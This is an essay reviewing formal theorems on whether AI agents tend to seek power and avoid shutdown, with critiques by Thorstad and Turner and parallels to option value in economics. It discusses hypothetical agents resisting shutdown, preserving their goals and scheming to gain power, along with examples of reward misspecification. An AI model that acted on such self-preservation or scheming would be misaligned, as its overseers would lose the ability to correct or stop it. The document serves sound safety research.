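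Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable and will eventually train agents that seek power over people. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it takes retargetability as a premise. The argument about real training also assumes that different reward settings would give an agent different internal goals. Turner and Tadepalli don't see how to apply the theorem to partly observable environments with infinitely many states, which many realistic tasks may resemble.

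### Goals that fit the training

Training makes some permutations of a reward function more plausible than others. For example, an agent that has learned to fetch coins probably doesn't have the goal of avoiding them. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only the goals that fit what the agent did in training.

They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, that may differ from the one its trainers used. A goal is training-compatible if the agent's actions in the states it visited during training are all optimal for that goal. For example, agents trained on levels of the video game CoinRun with a coin at the far end can learn either to reach the coin or to reach the end, since both goals fit the training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the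 end.

The theorem concerns an agent in a state it never visited in training, where one of its actions shuts it down. It never visited the off state in training either, and it can't get back to any state that it did visit. No reward is negative. The agent collects the off state's reward only once, but it can return to some other states again and again.

Take one of these, say a room that is ten steps away and in which the agent can stay. Let V be the number of visits it would make to the room, with each visit discounted according to how much later it comes than the moment of shutdown. Then

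V = γ⁹ + γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + … = γ⁹ / (1 − γ),

which is about 3.9 when γ is 0.9 but only 0.67 when γ is 0.8. If shutting down is optimal, the reward for the off state must be at least V times the reward for the room. When V is greater than 1, the off state therefore has the higher reward of the two, leaving aside the case in which both are zero. Now swap the rewards. Going to the room earns V times the higher reward, while shutting down earns the lower reward once, so shutting down is no longer optimal.

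Krakovna and Kramar argue that the swapped goal is still training-compatible, because it changes rewards only in states that the agent didn't visit. If V exceeds 1 for *n* states, there are *n* such swaps, so by retargetability at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. This lower bound is half when *n* is 1 and 99% when *n* is 99. As γ approaches 1, V grows without limit for every state the agent can reach and revisit, so all of these states eventually count towards *n*.

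The model's assumptions favour survival because the agent receives the off state's reward only once. In the model of Turner and colleagues, an agent in a terminal state keeps receiving that state's reward forever. The ban on negative rewards also favours survival, since an agent that expected only losses could cut them short by shutting down.

The claim about swapped goals also requires that no untried action in training would have led to the new states, a condition Krakovna and Kramar don't list. Otherwise, raising the rewards in those states could make such an action better than the one the agent took, and the swapped goal would no longer fit the training. They do list the assumption that training picks at random among the compatible goals. Without it, *n*/(*n* + 1) would not be a probability that the agent avoids shutdown.

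### Randomly drawn desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) starts from the same ignorance about goals but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each way the world could turn out, or "world" for short, gets a number for how well it satisfies her. The numbers for different worlds are independent, and each is equally likely to fall above or below a common average by any given amount. Sia then chooses whatever has the highest expected utility.

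Gallow describes the worlds in enough detail to include what Sia did, so no world can result from two different acts. He thinks earlier formal work was wrong to leave out such details. For example, a Sia who wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to seize more matter, and a model that records only the final stock of resources can't represent this preference.

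In a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent numbers, each symmetric about the same average, so the difference is symmetric about zero. So if Sia had to choose between shutting down and carrying on, with no choices afterwards, her random desires would give no reason to expect her to carry on.

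Three biases appear in more complicated decisions. One is that Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, provided she has at least three options and the values she assigns to all worlds come from the same normal distribution. If an act is certain to lead to one world, its expected utility varies as much as the desires themselves. A coin toss between two worlds averages their values, so its expected utility tends to be closer to the middle and is less likely to be the highest or lowest. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources or improving one's own mind leaves less to chance. If anything, improving her mind may leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what a cleverer version of herself would choose.

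Sia also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. Keeping them gives her the better of two worlds, judged by her present desires, while changing them gives her just one. If the values she presently assigns to these three worlds are independent draws from one continuous distribution, keeping her desires is best with probability 2/3. However, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

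The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. For example, Sia might be offered five different prizes, one a day, and each day she can take the prize and end the game or wait for the next. With the same kind of random draw, the first prize is her favourite only one time in five, so she usually waits. The count of six goals rests on the same reasoning, and Gallow and Turner's group agree on this point.

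Gallow denies that a bias towards later choices is a bias towards survival or power. In his Russian roulette example, an agent called Sia can end the game and certainly survive, or play a round that kills her with probability 1/6. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. Nearly all her possible plans begin by playing, because playing can lead to more choices. So if she picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play, even though playing is more likely to kill her. Whether the bias protects an agent's life therefore depends on the decision the agent faces, and Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all possible decisions.

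Like Thorstad, Gallow rejects the step from "useful to have" to "rational to pursue", stressing that pursuing something takes time and may fail. He argues that calling these costs trivial for a superintelligence assumes something about its desires, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want. If "power" means being able to pursue one's ends at no cost, then power is useful by definition, but this doesn't set it apart from other things that are useful when free, such as birthday candles.

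Gallow's examples show that survival, resources and having many later choices don't always occur together, but they don't show that such exceptions are common. Where shutdown ends all choice and carrying on leaves many choices open without much danger, the bias Gallow identifies favours carrying on.

### Decision trees and the limits of ranking by power

Tarsney tries to give a nontrivial definition of power that doesn't depend on any particular environment. An agent moves through a finite decision tree, where each fork is either the agent's choice or a matter of chance, until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. A plan for a tree gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. The agent's options at a position in the tree are the lotteries it can still bring about from there.

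The agent maximises expected utility and assigns utilities only to final outcomes. Tarsney puts three conditions on the random process that generates these utilities. It must treat all outcomes alike, so that permuting the utilities doesn't change their probability. It must not rule out any range of utilities in advance, and it must almost never make the agent indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent.

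A ranking of positions can be instrumentally convergent in three strengths, defined by how the agent behaves when it must choose between a higher position and a lower one. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every random process that meets the three conditions.

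One position can be said to offer more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. This ranking is strictly convergent because an agent in the stronger position can always copy what it would have done in the weaker one, and for some range of utilities an extra lottery is strictly better. Survival fits this pattern if a living agent could, by doing nothing, produce the same lottery as if it were dead.

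If the stronger position extends the set of lotteries in every direction, the ranking is absolutely convergent. The stronger position lets the agent take its favourite lottery from the weaker position and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Extra money or computing power might have this effect, with some idealisation. Tarsney also uses this result to answer the charge of triviality, since his theorem implies that almost any such agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position.

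Real choices seldom look like this, because nearly every action closes off something. One might instead compare positions by the size of their sets of lotteries, allowing outcomes to be swapped as in the 2021 theorems. But if one set contains a relabelled copy of the other, the ranking is only weakly convergent. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives three outcomes the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into one of the two from going down, so going down offers more by this measure. Yet the agent goes up whenever it prefers the first outcome to the second, which happens half the time. The ranking is strictly convergent if the copy lies in the interior of the larger set.

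All these rankings leave many pairs of positions unranked, and Tarsney proves that no other definition can avoid this. One example has four outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

- An agent that is easy to please gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0. Eliminating the bad outcome is worth 1 to it, and boosting a good one is worth 5/6.
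- An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Eliminating a bad outcome is worth 1/3 to it, and boosting the good one is worth 1/2.

A random process can meet all three conditions while producing almost only agents of the first kind, or almost only agents of the second. Whichever position a ranking puts higher, some permitted process will therefore make the agent more likely to choose the other, so a ranking of all positions can't be even weakly convergent. Tarsney concludes that any notion of power derived purely from first principles will either leave some options unranked or fail to predict what agents choose. More mathematics won't remove this limit, because the missing information is how the agents acquire their goals.

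The limit matters less when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power makes every lottery available, so no agent of this kind prefers another position to it. Expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent might still decline it if the attempt had serious enough downsides or its present prospects were already very good. Tarsney expects the theorems to be much less predictive in a world of many competing powers, where no agent can realistically gain such control and seeking it means giving up other good things.

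Someone can have absolute power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's power. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each of them can bring about any outcome. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, and Tarsney leaves the mathematics of that case to future work.

### What each result assumes

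Each of these five results requires a description of the agent's options, and all except the one about regions also require a rule for counting goals or drawing them at random. None of them requires any fact about computers or people.

| Result | Agent | Goals | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Maximises the utility of the final state | Indifferent, or nearly so, to one region | Separate regions, one of which yields resources that are useful elsewhere |
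| Turner and Tadepalli | Any procedure that permuting its parameter can redirect | All permutations of a parameter count equally | One set of outcomes is larger, in the sense that choices can be redirected to it in more ways |
| Krakovna and Kramar | Acts optimally for a learned goal and gives enough weight to the future | A random draw from the goals that fit the training, with no negative rewards | New states with no way back to familiar ones, an off state that pays once, and others the agent can revisit |
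| Gallow | Maximises expected utility | Independent and symmetric for each detailed world | The full structure of the decision, including any later choices |
| Tarsney | Maximises expected utility over final outcomes | Any random process that treats outcomes alike, rules out no range of utilities and almost never yields total indifference | A finite decision tree, with the lotteries available at each position |

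## Why a theorem about most goals does not predict a particular system

As with the count of six goals, a theorem about most goals can predict what a particular system will do only when combined with some account of how that system gets its goal.

### How much power, and at what cost to others

Thorstad distinguishes three claims: power is useful for many goals (Goal Realization), many agents are likely to pursue it (Goal Pursuit), and many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain ends so far that success would permanently disempower humanity (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit). The third claim is much stronger than the second. Nearly everyone seeks some money, for example, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly for fear of failure but also because most people find the prospect unappealing.

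Arguments that AI will seek power and cause a catastrophe need the third claim. One informal argument for it starts from misalignment, meaning that a system has goals its makers would not want. But misalignment comes in degrees, and Thorstad points out that a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. A catastrophe requires an agent that cares far too little about not disempowering people, or that values something else enough to outweigh that concern.

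Training has produced wrong goals. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to collect keys when it should have used them to open chests. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model that can state the right answer may still act differently when it has the means and a reason to.

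The theorems offer a formal argument, but mostly about shutdown and keeping options open. Thorstad calls this "premise shifting". In his view, a tendency to avoid shutdown helps explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't explain why an agent would try. Taking every resource may not be the surest way to keep options open. Gallow notes that disempowering people might also close options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with. A desire for POWER doesn't explain why an agent would try to disempower people either. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, and those goals could include helping people or saving whales.

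Thorstad's ordering slightly underrates the theorems. The result about shutdown covers most rearrangements of every reward function, including harmless ones, so if it described a real machine, it would imply a conflict with anyone who wanted to turn that machine off. But the theorem doesn't distinguish between a machine that avoids shutdown by being too useful to turn off and one that avoids it by taking over the world.

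### An agent that prefers to shut down

Thorstad's next example uses the environment from the 2021 paper, which has an off state and two rooms. He gives the agent the values (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1), one for each state. The first row below shows which state has each value, and the other rows show two of the permutations he considers.

| Values | Off | Start | Left passage | L1 | L2 | Right passage | R1 | R2 | Best in the long run |
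|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | off |
| Off and R2 swapped | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | right |
| Off and L1 swapped | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | left |

There are 1,680 different ways to arrange these eight numbers. For an agent that cares only about its average reward per step, at least one room is strictly better than the off state in 1,210 of them. The off state is strictly best in 321, and the remaining 149 are ties. So the agent does better by carrying on in most arrangements, but this agent has the values in the first row. It gets 3 per step by shutting down, 2 by going left and 1 by going right, so it shuts down. Thorstad calls the permutations "motivationally inert" because an agent maximizes its own values and has no reason to consult rearrangements of them.

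A defender of the theorems could reply that this agent got its arrangement by luck. Slightly different training might have given it one of the others, so a developer who trains many agents should expect most of them to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad answers with the example of his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, which he values at 1 and −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, the four values can be assigned to the four acts in 24 ways, and a crime is the best choice in 18 of them. It doesn't follow that he had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing and his capacity to learn made some assignments far more likely than others, and adding more crimes to the list would barely change that.

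The comparison leaves open whether training shapes an AI system's values as reliably as upbringing shapes a person's. This is an empirical question that the 2021 model can't settle because it doesn't represent learning.

An earlier working paper, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), calls this problem "designer neutrality". The theorems describe what would happen if designers used no judgment, but we want to know what will happen given the choices they make. Thorstad applies the point to the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in which an agent takes the resources out of a region it gives little weight. If designers give the region where people live a large weight, the same theorems imply that the agent will move resources into it. This offers limited reassurance, because an agent in the toy example still rearranges a region it cares about to suit itself, and a trained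 network has no single parameter that sets how much weight it gives humanity.

In the working paper, Thorstad also objects that many such arguments describe an agent wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand the reasons against doing so. A defender can answer that the agent may understand those reasons without caring about them. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue for this, but the theorems don't provide that argument.

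Krakovna and Kramar partly answer the objection about designers by considering only training-compatible goals, but they still assume the goal is drawn at random from that set.

### Dreamland

The count also depends on how the modeller represents the off state. Thorstad replaces it with a network of states that the agent can never leave, though it can move between any two of them in a single step. He calls the network Dreamland and suggests each state could be a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

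If the agent can also stay put in any of these states, three of them are enough for Dreamland to contain a copy of either room, with one state matching the passage and the other two matching the room's two states. Proposition 6.9 of the 2021 paper then applies, with Dreamland as the larger side. It follows that, at every discount rate and for most reward distributions, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as going left or going right.

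The majority grows with the size of the network. In the original environment, the agent can remain in four states (off, L1, R1 and R2). If all rewards differ, the off state has the highest reward of the four in a quarter of all arrangements. With 97 states in Dreamland, the agent can remain in 100 states, and the best of them is in Dreamland in 97% of arrangements. By the reasoning that led from the original model to agents that resist shutdown, we should now expect agents that go to Dreamland.

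Thorstad thinks that Turner and colleagues could accept the conclusion, but then developers could easily remove the threat just by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are all much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but it abandons the way of counting that produced the original result. If 97 quiet states can deserve the same treatment as one, we can infer little about how an agent will treat shutdown from the fact that a modeller drew it as one state.

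### Which differences a goal can register

A better count would separate outcomes only by differences that could affect reward under a plausible goal. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can go left to two end states, both marked with a triangle, or right to three end states marked with circles or stars. If each state can have its own reward, his earlier theorems guarantee that at least half of the arrangements of rewards favour going right. If reward depends only on the shape, there are only three rewards to arrange, and at least two thirds of the arrangements favour going right. Similarly, an agent whose reward depended only on features shared by all of Dreamland's states would treat the whole network as one outcome.

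In other cases, the swapping argument fails under this restriction. Suppose that going left ends at the point (−1, −1) on a map, going right ends at (1, 1), and the reward at a point (x, y) is ax + by. The reward is −(a + b) at the left end and a + b at the right. Swapping the weights a and b leaves their sum unchanged, so if the sum is negative, left has the higher reward under both versions of the goal. Negating both weights would reverse the preference, but that is not a permutation.

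Turner's general condition is that the swap must turn each plausible goal that favours the smaller set of outcomes into another plausible goal. In mathematical terms, the set of plausible goals must be closed under the swap. If it isn't, the proof fails, although agents may still seek power for other reasons. Turner considers an agent that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II* and gets a reward based on the resources it holds at the end. If any resource has a positive weight, a good learning process will teach the agent to gather that resource. If all the weights are negative, the agent will throw its resources away, even if it then loses. A designer who wants a strong player will choose positive weights. Designers' choices can therefore make power-seeking more or less likely than a neutral count suggests.

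The proportion of goals that favour staying on also depends on how much detail those goals distinguish. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, twice. The first press either turns the agent off or leaves it on. If the agent is still on, the second press decides which of two pictures it sees; otherwise, the second press has no effect. There are four complete records of presses and observations, two for each result of the first press. If a goal gives each record its own value, half of the ways to assign those values favour being off. But if a goal depends only on what the agent observes, the two "off" records count as one, and two thirds of the assignments favour staying on. The environment is the same in both cases, so studying it alone cannot settle which fraction to use.

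### Turner's change of mind

Turner came to doubt that his results are very informative about real systems. In May 2023 he added a note to the top of his early blog post about them, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend).

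His reason is that the reward function is the agent's goal in the theorems, but in many training methods reward is a number that controls how strongly an update reinforces what the network has just done. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish may strengthen its routines for spotting rubbish, approaching it and putting it away, but the robot need not represent the reward or want more of it. A theorem about the policies that are optimal for a reward function therefore need not describe a network trained with that function.

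Other researchers object that this account fits only algorithms that adjust a policy directly. They argue that an agent that plans using a model of its actions' consequences might well come to aim at its reward. Even if they are right about some agents, someone would still have to show that a given system is one of them.

Turner didn't abandon the theorems entirely. In his note, he points to his later work with Tadepalli, which he thinks treated reward more realistically. He has also suggested that the theorems may apply to a utility function inside a system's own planner. If a system scores possible plans by their expected results, the scoring function serves as the goal, and one can ask what most rearrangements of those scores would favour. Applying the theorems this way would require knowing which outcomes the planner distinguishes and how training could have changed their scores.

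Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) criticizes a related argument about "schemers", systems that hide their real goals in order to gain power later. According to that argument, training will probably produce a schemer because far more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. Turner repeats an example from other critics to show the flaw in this reasoning. Researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs. There are 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit all the examples. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every new problem. Someone reasoning from this count would expect the network to fail to learn addition, but it succeeded. In a footnote, Turner includes his own two papers on power-seeking among the counting arguments he considers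 irrelevant.

A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* objects that the people best known for counting arguments don't endorse counting functions. One alternative is to count the settings of a network's parameters. Many settings can produce the same function, so a tiny minority of functions could account for a large share of the settings. This count would be a better guide to training, but Turner replies that nobody understands the space of settings well enough to do it. The example of addition shows that what most functions do is a poor guide to what training produces. It doesn't show that trained systems will lack a desire for power, and Turner doesn't claim that it does.

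### Whether the theorems shift the burden of proof

A count of reward functions can't replace evidence from watching AI systems. A commenter on *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that resources help agents achieve their goals, so the burden of proof is on anyone who denies the risk. The commenter compares the theorems to equations for gravity, because people expected unsupported objects to fall long before anyone had the mathematics. But those people had watched objects fall, and the corresponding evidence here would come from watching AI systems.

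Another defence is that designers must give a system an unusual goal for it to be safe. In *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, a LessWrong discussion, a participant defends earlier writers who held that the vast majority of possible goals for a superintelligent AI would lead to disaster. Even a modest goal, such as putting a strawberry on a plate and then doing nothing else, seemed to fail once people worked out the details. The participant compares safe goals to one particular map of a distant planet's surface. We can be confident that the planet doesn't match that map, even though planets' surfaces aren't drawn at random from all possible maps. An opponent replies that the argument is circular because it assumes that goals are large-scale and unbounded. The participant accepts that later research on bounded goals has made safe ones look less impossible.

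The comparison with the planet fails on the most important point, because developers are trying to produce acceptable goals, while nobody is trying to make the planet match the map. How often developers miss, and by how much, depends on their methods. Dreamland adds a further difficulty. If modeling the off state differently can reverse what most goals favor, we can't use that majority to assign the burden of proof until someone has defended the original model.

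Turner showed that a preference for simple goals would not remove the dangerous ones altogether. If a short program computes a reward function that favours shutdown, a slightly longer program can run it and then swap the labels that the theorem requires, which gives a reward function that favours survival. If the swap adds *c* bits, and each extra bit halves a program's probability, the goals that favour survival must have at least 2⁻ᶜ times the total probability of those that favour shutdown. This is about one thousandth when *c* is 10. Turner thinks the true ratio is probably much higher, but the proof guarantees only this minimum, so it leaves open whether the dangerous goals are common.

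Still, the tendency in the theorems does not depend on a survival instinct, so the lack of one is not a good reason for complacency. Anyone who predicts that a capable agent will accept or resist shutdown has to point to something about its goal, its training or its options.

### What a system learns by proving the theorem

Turner warns in an early post that it ["won't tell you when you should seek power for your own goals"]. The warning also applies to a machine that finds the proof for itself. Suppose the agent with the values (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1) proves that most permutations of any reward function favour staying on. It has learned a fact about a set of goals. To find out what its own goal favours, it has to compare 3, 2 and 1, which it could have done without the theorem, and the comparison still favours shutting down.

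The theorem doesn't show that an agent unsure of its own goal should avoid shutting down. Suppose the agent knows only that its values are some arrangement of those eight numbers, and it regards every arrangement as equally likely. The numbers average 9/8, so if the agent will never learn which arrangement is its own, the off state and both rooms each offer an expected reward of 9/8 per step in the long run. Shutting down is then exactly as good as carrying on, even though most of the arrangements favour carrying on.

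The answer changes if the agent will learn its values after it enters the right passage. It can then choose the better of R1 and R2, for an average value of 25/14, or about 1.79. The difference of about 0.66 is option value, the extra value of keeping later choices open until more is known. A mathematics-only system with the proof would have this reason to carry on only if it also had a goal and expected to learn which outcomes best serve that goal while it could still choose.

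## The same result found separately in several fields

In the last example, an agent had a reason to keep two rooms open because it expected to learn which one it valued more. Economists named this reason option value long before anyone applied it to AI. Statisticians, philosophers, roboticists and board game players have used closely related reasoning on largely unrelated problems. If so many people found it, a machine that proves theorems might find it too. How strongly this history supports that guess depends on whether these people found the same idea, whether they found it separately, and what they knew when they started.

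### Two inequalities

Most of these results rest on two facts about maxima. The first is that adding options never makes the best one worse. If every member of a set A also belongs to a set B, the best member of A is also in B, so the maximum over B is at least as large as the maximum over A.

The second fact concerns the order of learning and choosing. Let Xₐ be the payoff of option *a*, which depends on something the agent doesn't yet know. Whatever that turns out to be, the best payoff is at least as large as the payoff of any particular option:

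max X ≥ Xₐ.

Taking the expected value of both sides preserves the inequality, so E[max X] ≥ E[Xₐ]. This holds for every option, including the one with the highest expected payoff. Therefore

E[max X] ≥ max E[X].

The left side is the expected payoff of someone who learns before choosing, and the right side is the expected payoff of someone who has to choose first. The two are equal only if a single option is certain to be best, or tied for best.

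POWER has the form of the left side, since it averages the best available result over many reward functions. Neither inequality implies that most goals favour the larger set of options. Proving that claim required the further argument about swapping rewards between states.

### Learning before choosing

Suppose a planner can build on a piece of land now or wait a year. Building now pays 1 at once. Next year it pays either 10 or −10, with equal chance, and nobody can undo it. By next year the planner will know which. Building now is worth

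1 + ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 1.

A planner who waits gives up the immediate 1 but builds next year only if the news is good, which is worth

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

Waiting is therefore better by 4. A planner who forgets about the coming news values building next year at its average payoff, 0. Waiting then seems worthless, so this planner builds now to collect the 1. The option value of waiting is the difference between its correct value and the mistaken one, 5 − 0 = 5. Even with this option value, building now would be the right choice if it paid 6 at once.

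In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher came to this problem from studies of pollution. They quote a complaint that such studies treated a matter of probability as though it were certain. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year, and the OECD credits both papers with introducing the idea into cost-benefit analysis.

In a later account, Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the basic model. A planner chooses whether to preserve or develop some land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. Let B₀ be the second-period benefit of leaving the land alone and B₁ the benefit of having developed it. The option value is

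E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

which is the gap between the two sides of the second inequality. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, and the planner in the example treats a gain and a loss of 10 as equally important. An older concept with the same name does depend on risk aversion and can be negative, so Arrow and Fisher called theirs "quasi-option value".

Fisher admits that replacing uncertain benefits with their average may seem irrational, but adds that this hasn't stopped "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author". These analysts kept ignoring the inequality even though they calculated expected values for a living and its proof takes only a few lines.

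Philosophers had met the same inequality in a different question: why should anyone gather more evidence before deciding? If the planner could find out today, at no cost, how the land would turn out, good news would lead to building at once, for a total of 11, and bad news to leaving the land alone, for 0. That averages 5.5, compared with 1 for deciding blind. More generally, let *e* be a piece of evidence that may leave some uncertainty. A decision-maker who sees it first expects

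E[max E(U | e)],

where U is the utility of an option and the maximum is over options. By the second inequality, this is at least max E(U), the best that the decision-maker can expect without looking.

The statistician I. J. Good published this argument in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that at least two people had anticipated it. Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher, gave a version in a 1931 paper on why we prefer probabilities based on more data. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, left an unpublished proof that later appeared as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990).

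In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that one experiment is at least as useful as another for every decision problem exactly when someone could reproduce the results of the second by adding random noise to the results of the first. This is a very strong form of Goal Realization for one means, information, because it covers every goal instead of most goals. Blackwell's criterion leaves many pairs of experiments unranked, much as Tarsney's rankings leave many positions unranked.

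These theorems hold only if information is free and harmless. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's general conclusion "clearly false" and traces the problem to the proof's presuppositions, one of which is that getting information doesn't change what the options are worth. But someone who learns the ending of a detective story before deciding whether to read it may spoil the better option, which was to read it.

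### The same formula for land and factories

A firm that can postpone building a factory until it sees next year's price faces a problem much like the planner's. In the 1990s Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a theory of such investments, comparing the chance to invest later with a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. In 1997 Fisher set out to show that their option value and the environmental one are formally equivalent. He also explains why Dixit and Pindyck described it as the value of being able to postpone, while environmental economists described it as the value of information. Under either description, the option has value only if the decision-maker can learn something while the decision is still open.

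However, the two measures are not quite equivalent. The investment measure is the value of the best plan with learning minus the value of the best plan without it. Fisher cancels the terms that the two plans share, which works only if waiting is the better choice in both. In the example above, the planner who ignores learning would build and get 1, so the investment measure is 5 − 1 = 4, while the environmental measure is 5. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, had already distinguished option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. He also found that some conclusions change when the planner can develop part of the land instead of all or none.

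### Preference for flexibility

In these examples the decision-maker's goal is fixed and the world is uncertain, whereas in the theorems about power the environment is known and the goal varies. The economist David Kreps worked on a case much closer to the one in the theorems.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people choose among sets of options from which they will later pick one item, as when someone chooses a restaurant before choosing a dish. Suppose a diner considers a menu at least as good as any part of it. The diner may strictly prefer a menu of fish and meat to either dish alone, which would make no sense for someone who already knew which dish they would want. Kreps proved that, given one further condition on how additions to a menu combine, such a person chooses as if uncertain about future tastes. The value of a menu M then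 has the form

V(M) = Σₛ max U(x, s),

where *s* stands for a possible future taste, U(x, s) is the utility of item *x* under that taste, and the maximum is over the items in M. Suppose the diner is equally likely to want fish or meat, and the preferred dish is worth 2 and the other 1. With the probabilities included in U, a menu with only one dish is worth 1.5, and a menu with both is worth 2.

If we replace tastes with reward functions and dishes with visit distributions, Kreps's formula is POWER before the adjustments for the present state's reward and the discount rate. But Kreps starts with a person's choices and constructs tastes that would explain them, whereas Turner and colleagues start with a distribution of goals and calculate how much an agent could achieve. Kreps's theorem therefore does not show that agents must prefer larger menus. Someone who is certain to want fish gains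 nothing when the restaurant adds meat, and a person on a diet may prefer a menu without dessert.

### Roads that suit many destinations

Turner and colleagues mention another economic precedent, turnpike theory, which studies how certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. Planners may want to move an economy from one mix of machines, buildings and materials to another. If they have enough time, the best plan typically keeps the economy near the mix that grows fastest for most of that time, then converts to the desired mix near the end. Similarly, a driver on a long journey takes the motorway even though neither home nor the destination is on it.

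Suppose the fastest mix grows by 5% a year, any other mix grows by 4%, and moving to the fastest mix and back destroys half of the capital. Over 100 years, capital grows to about 131 times its starting amount at 5% and about 50 times at 4%, so the economy that made the detour ends with about 30% more even after losing half. Over 10 years, the faster growth adds only about 10%, which is too little to make up for the loss.

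This is a case of convergence, because planners with very different final targets follow nearly the same path in the middle. But it relies on compound growth over a long horizon, and the two inequalities about maxima would not be enough to prove it. It is closer to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result about gathering resources than to the theorem about shutdown.

### Counting moves and measuring influence

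Players of Othello, a board game also known as Reversi, use a rougher version of the idea. A player's mobility is the number of legal moves available. Other things being equal, a player should prefer positions with higher mobility. Mobility is a substitute for searching every line of play to the end, which nobody can do, but it is imperfect because all of the available moves may be bad.

One starting point for Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv in *Empowerment* was the discovery of mobility, which they call a breakthrough in Othello strategy. They wanted a measure of which situations any animal or robot should prefer, so that designers would not have to invent a new utility function for each task. They were also puzzled by how animals survive when a single mistake can kill them, since death seems too sparse a signal for evolution to have taught each species what to do in every situation. Sugar for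 a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all seemed to help by giving the creature more options for what to do next.

Their answer was empowerment, which treats an agent's actions as messages that it sends to its own sensors through the world. If A is a sequence of *n* actions and S is the sensor reading afterwards, then empowerment is

max I(A; S),

where I(A; S) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the reading reveals about the actions, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random. When every action has a certain outcome, this reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has an empowerment of zero.

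*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv also from 2005, tests the measure on an infinite grid. In five steps the agent can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocks some paths and lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits for a nearby agent. A box the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent now controls the box's position as well as its own. Being able to push the box adds no empowerment if the agent cannot sense it.

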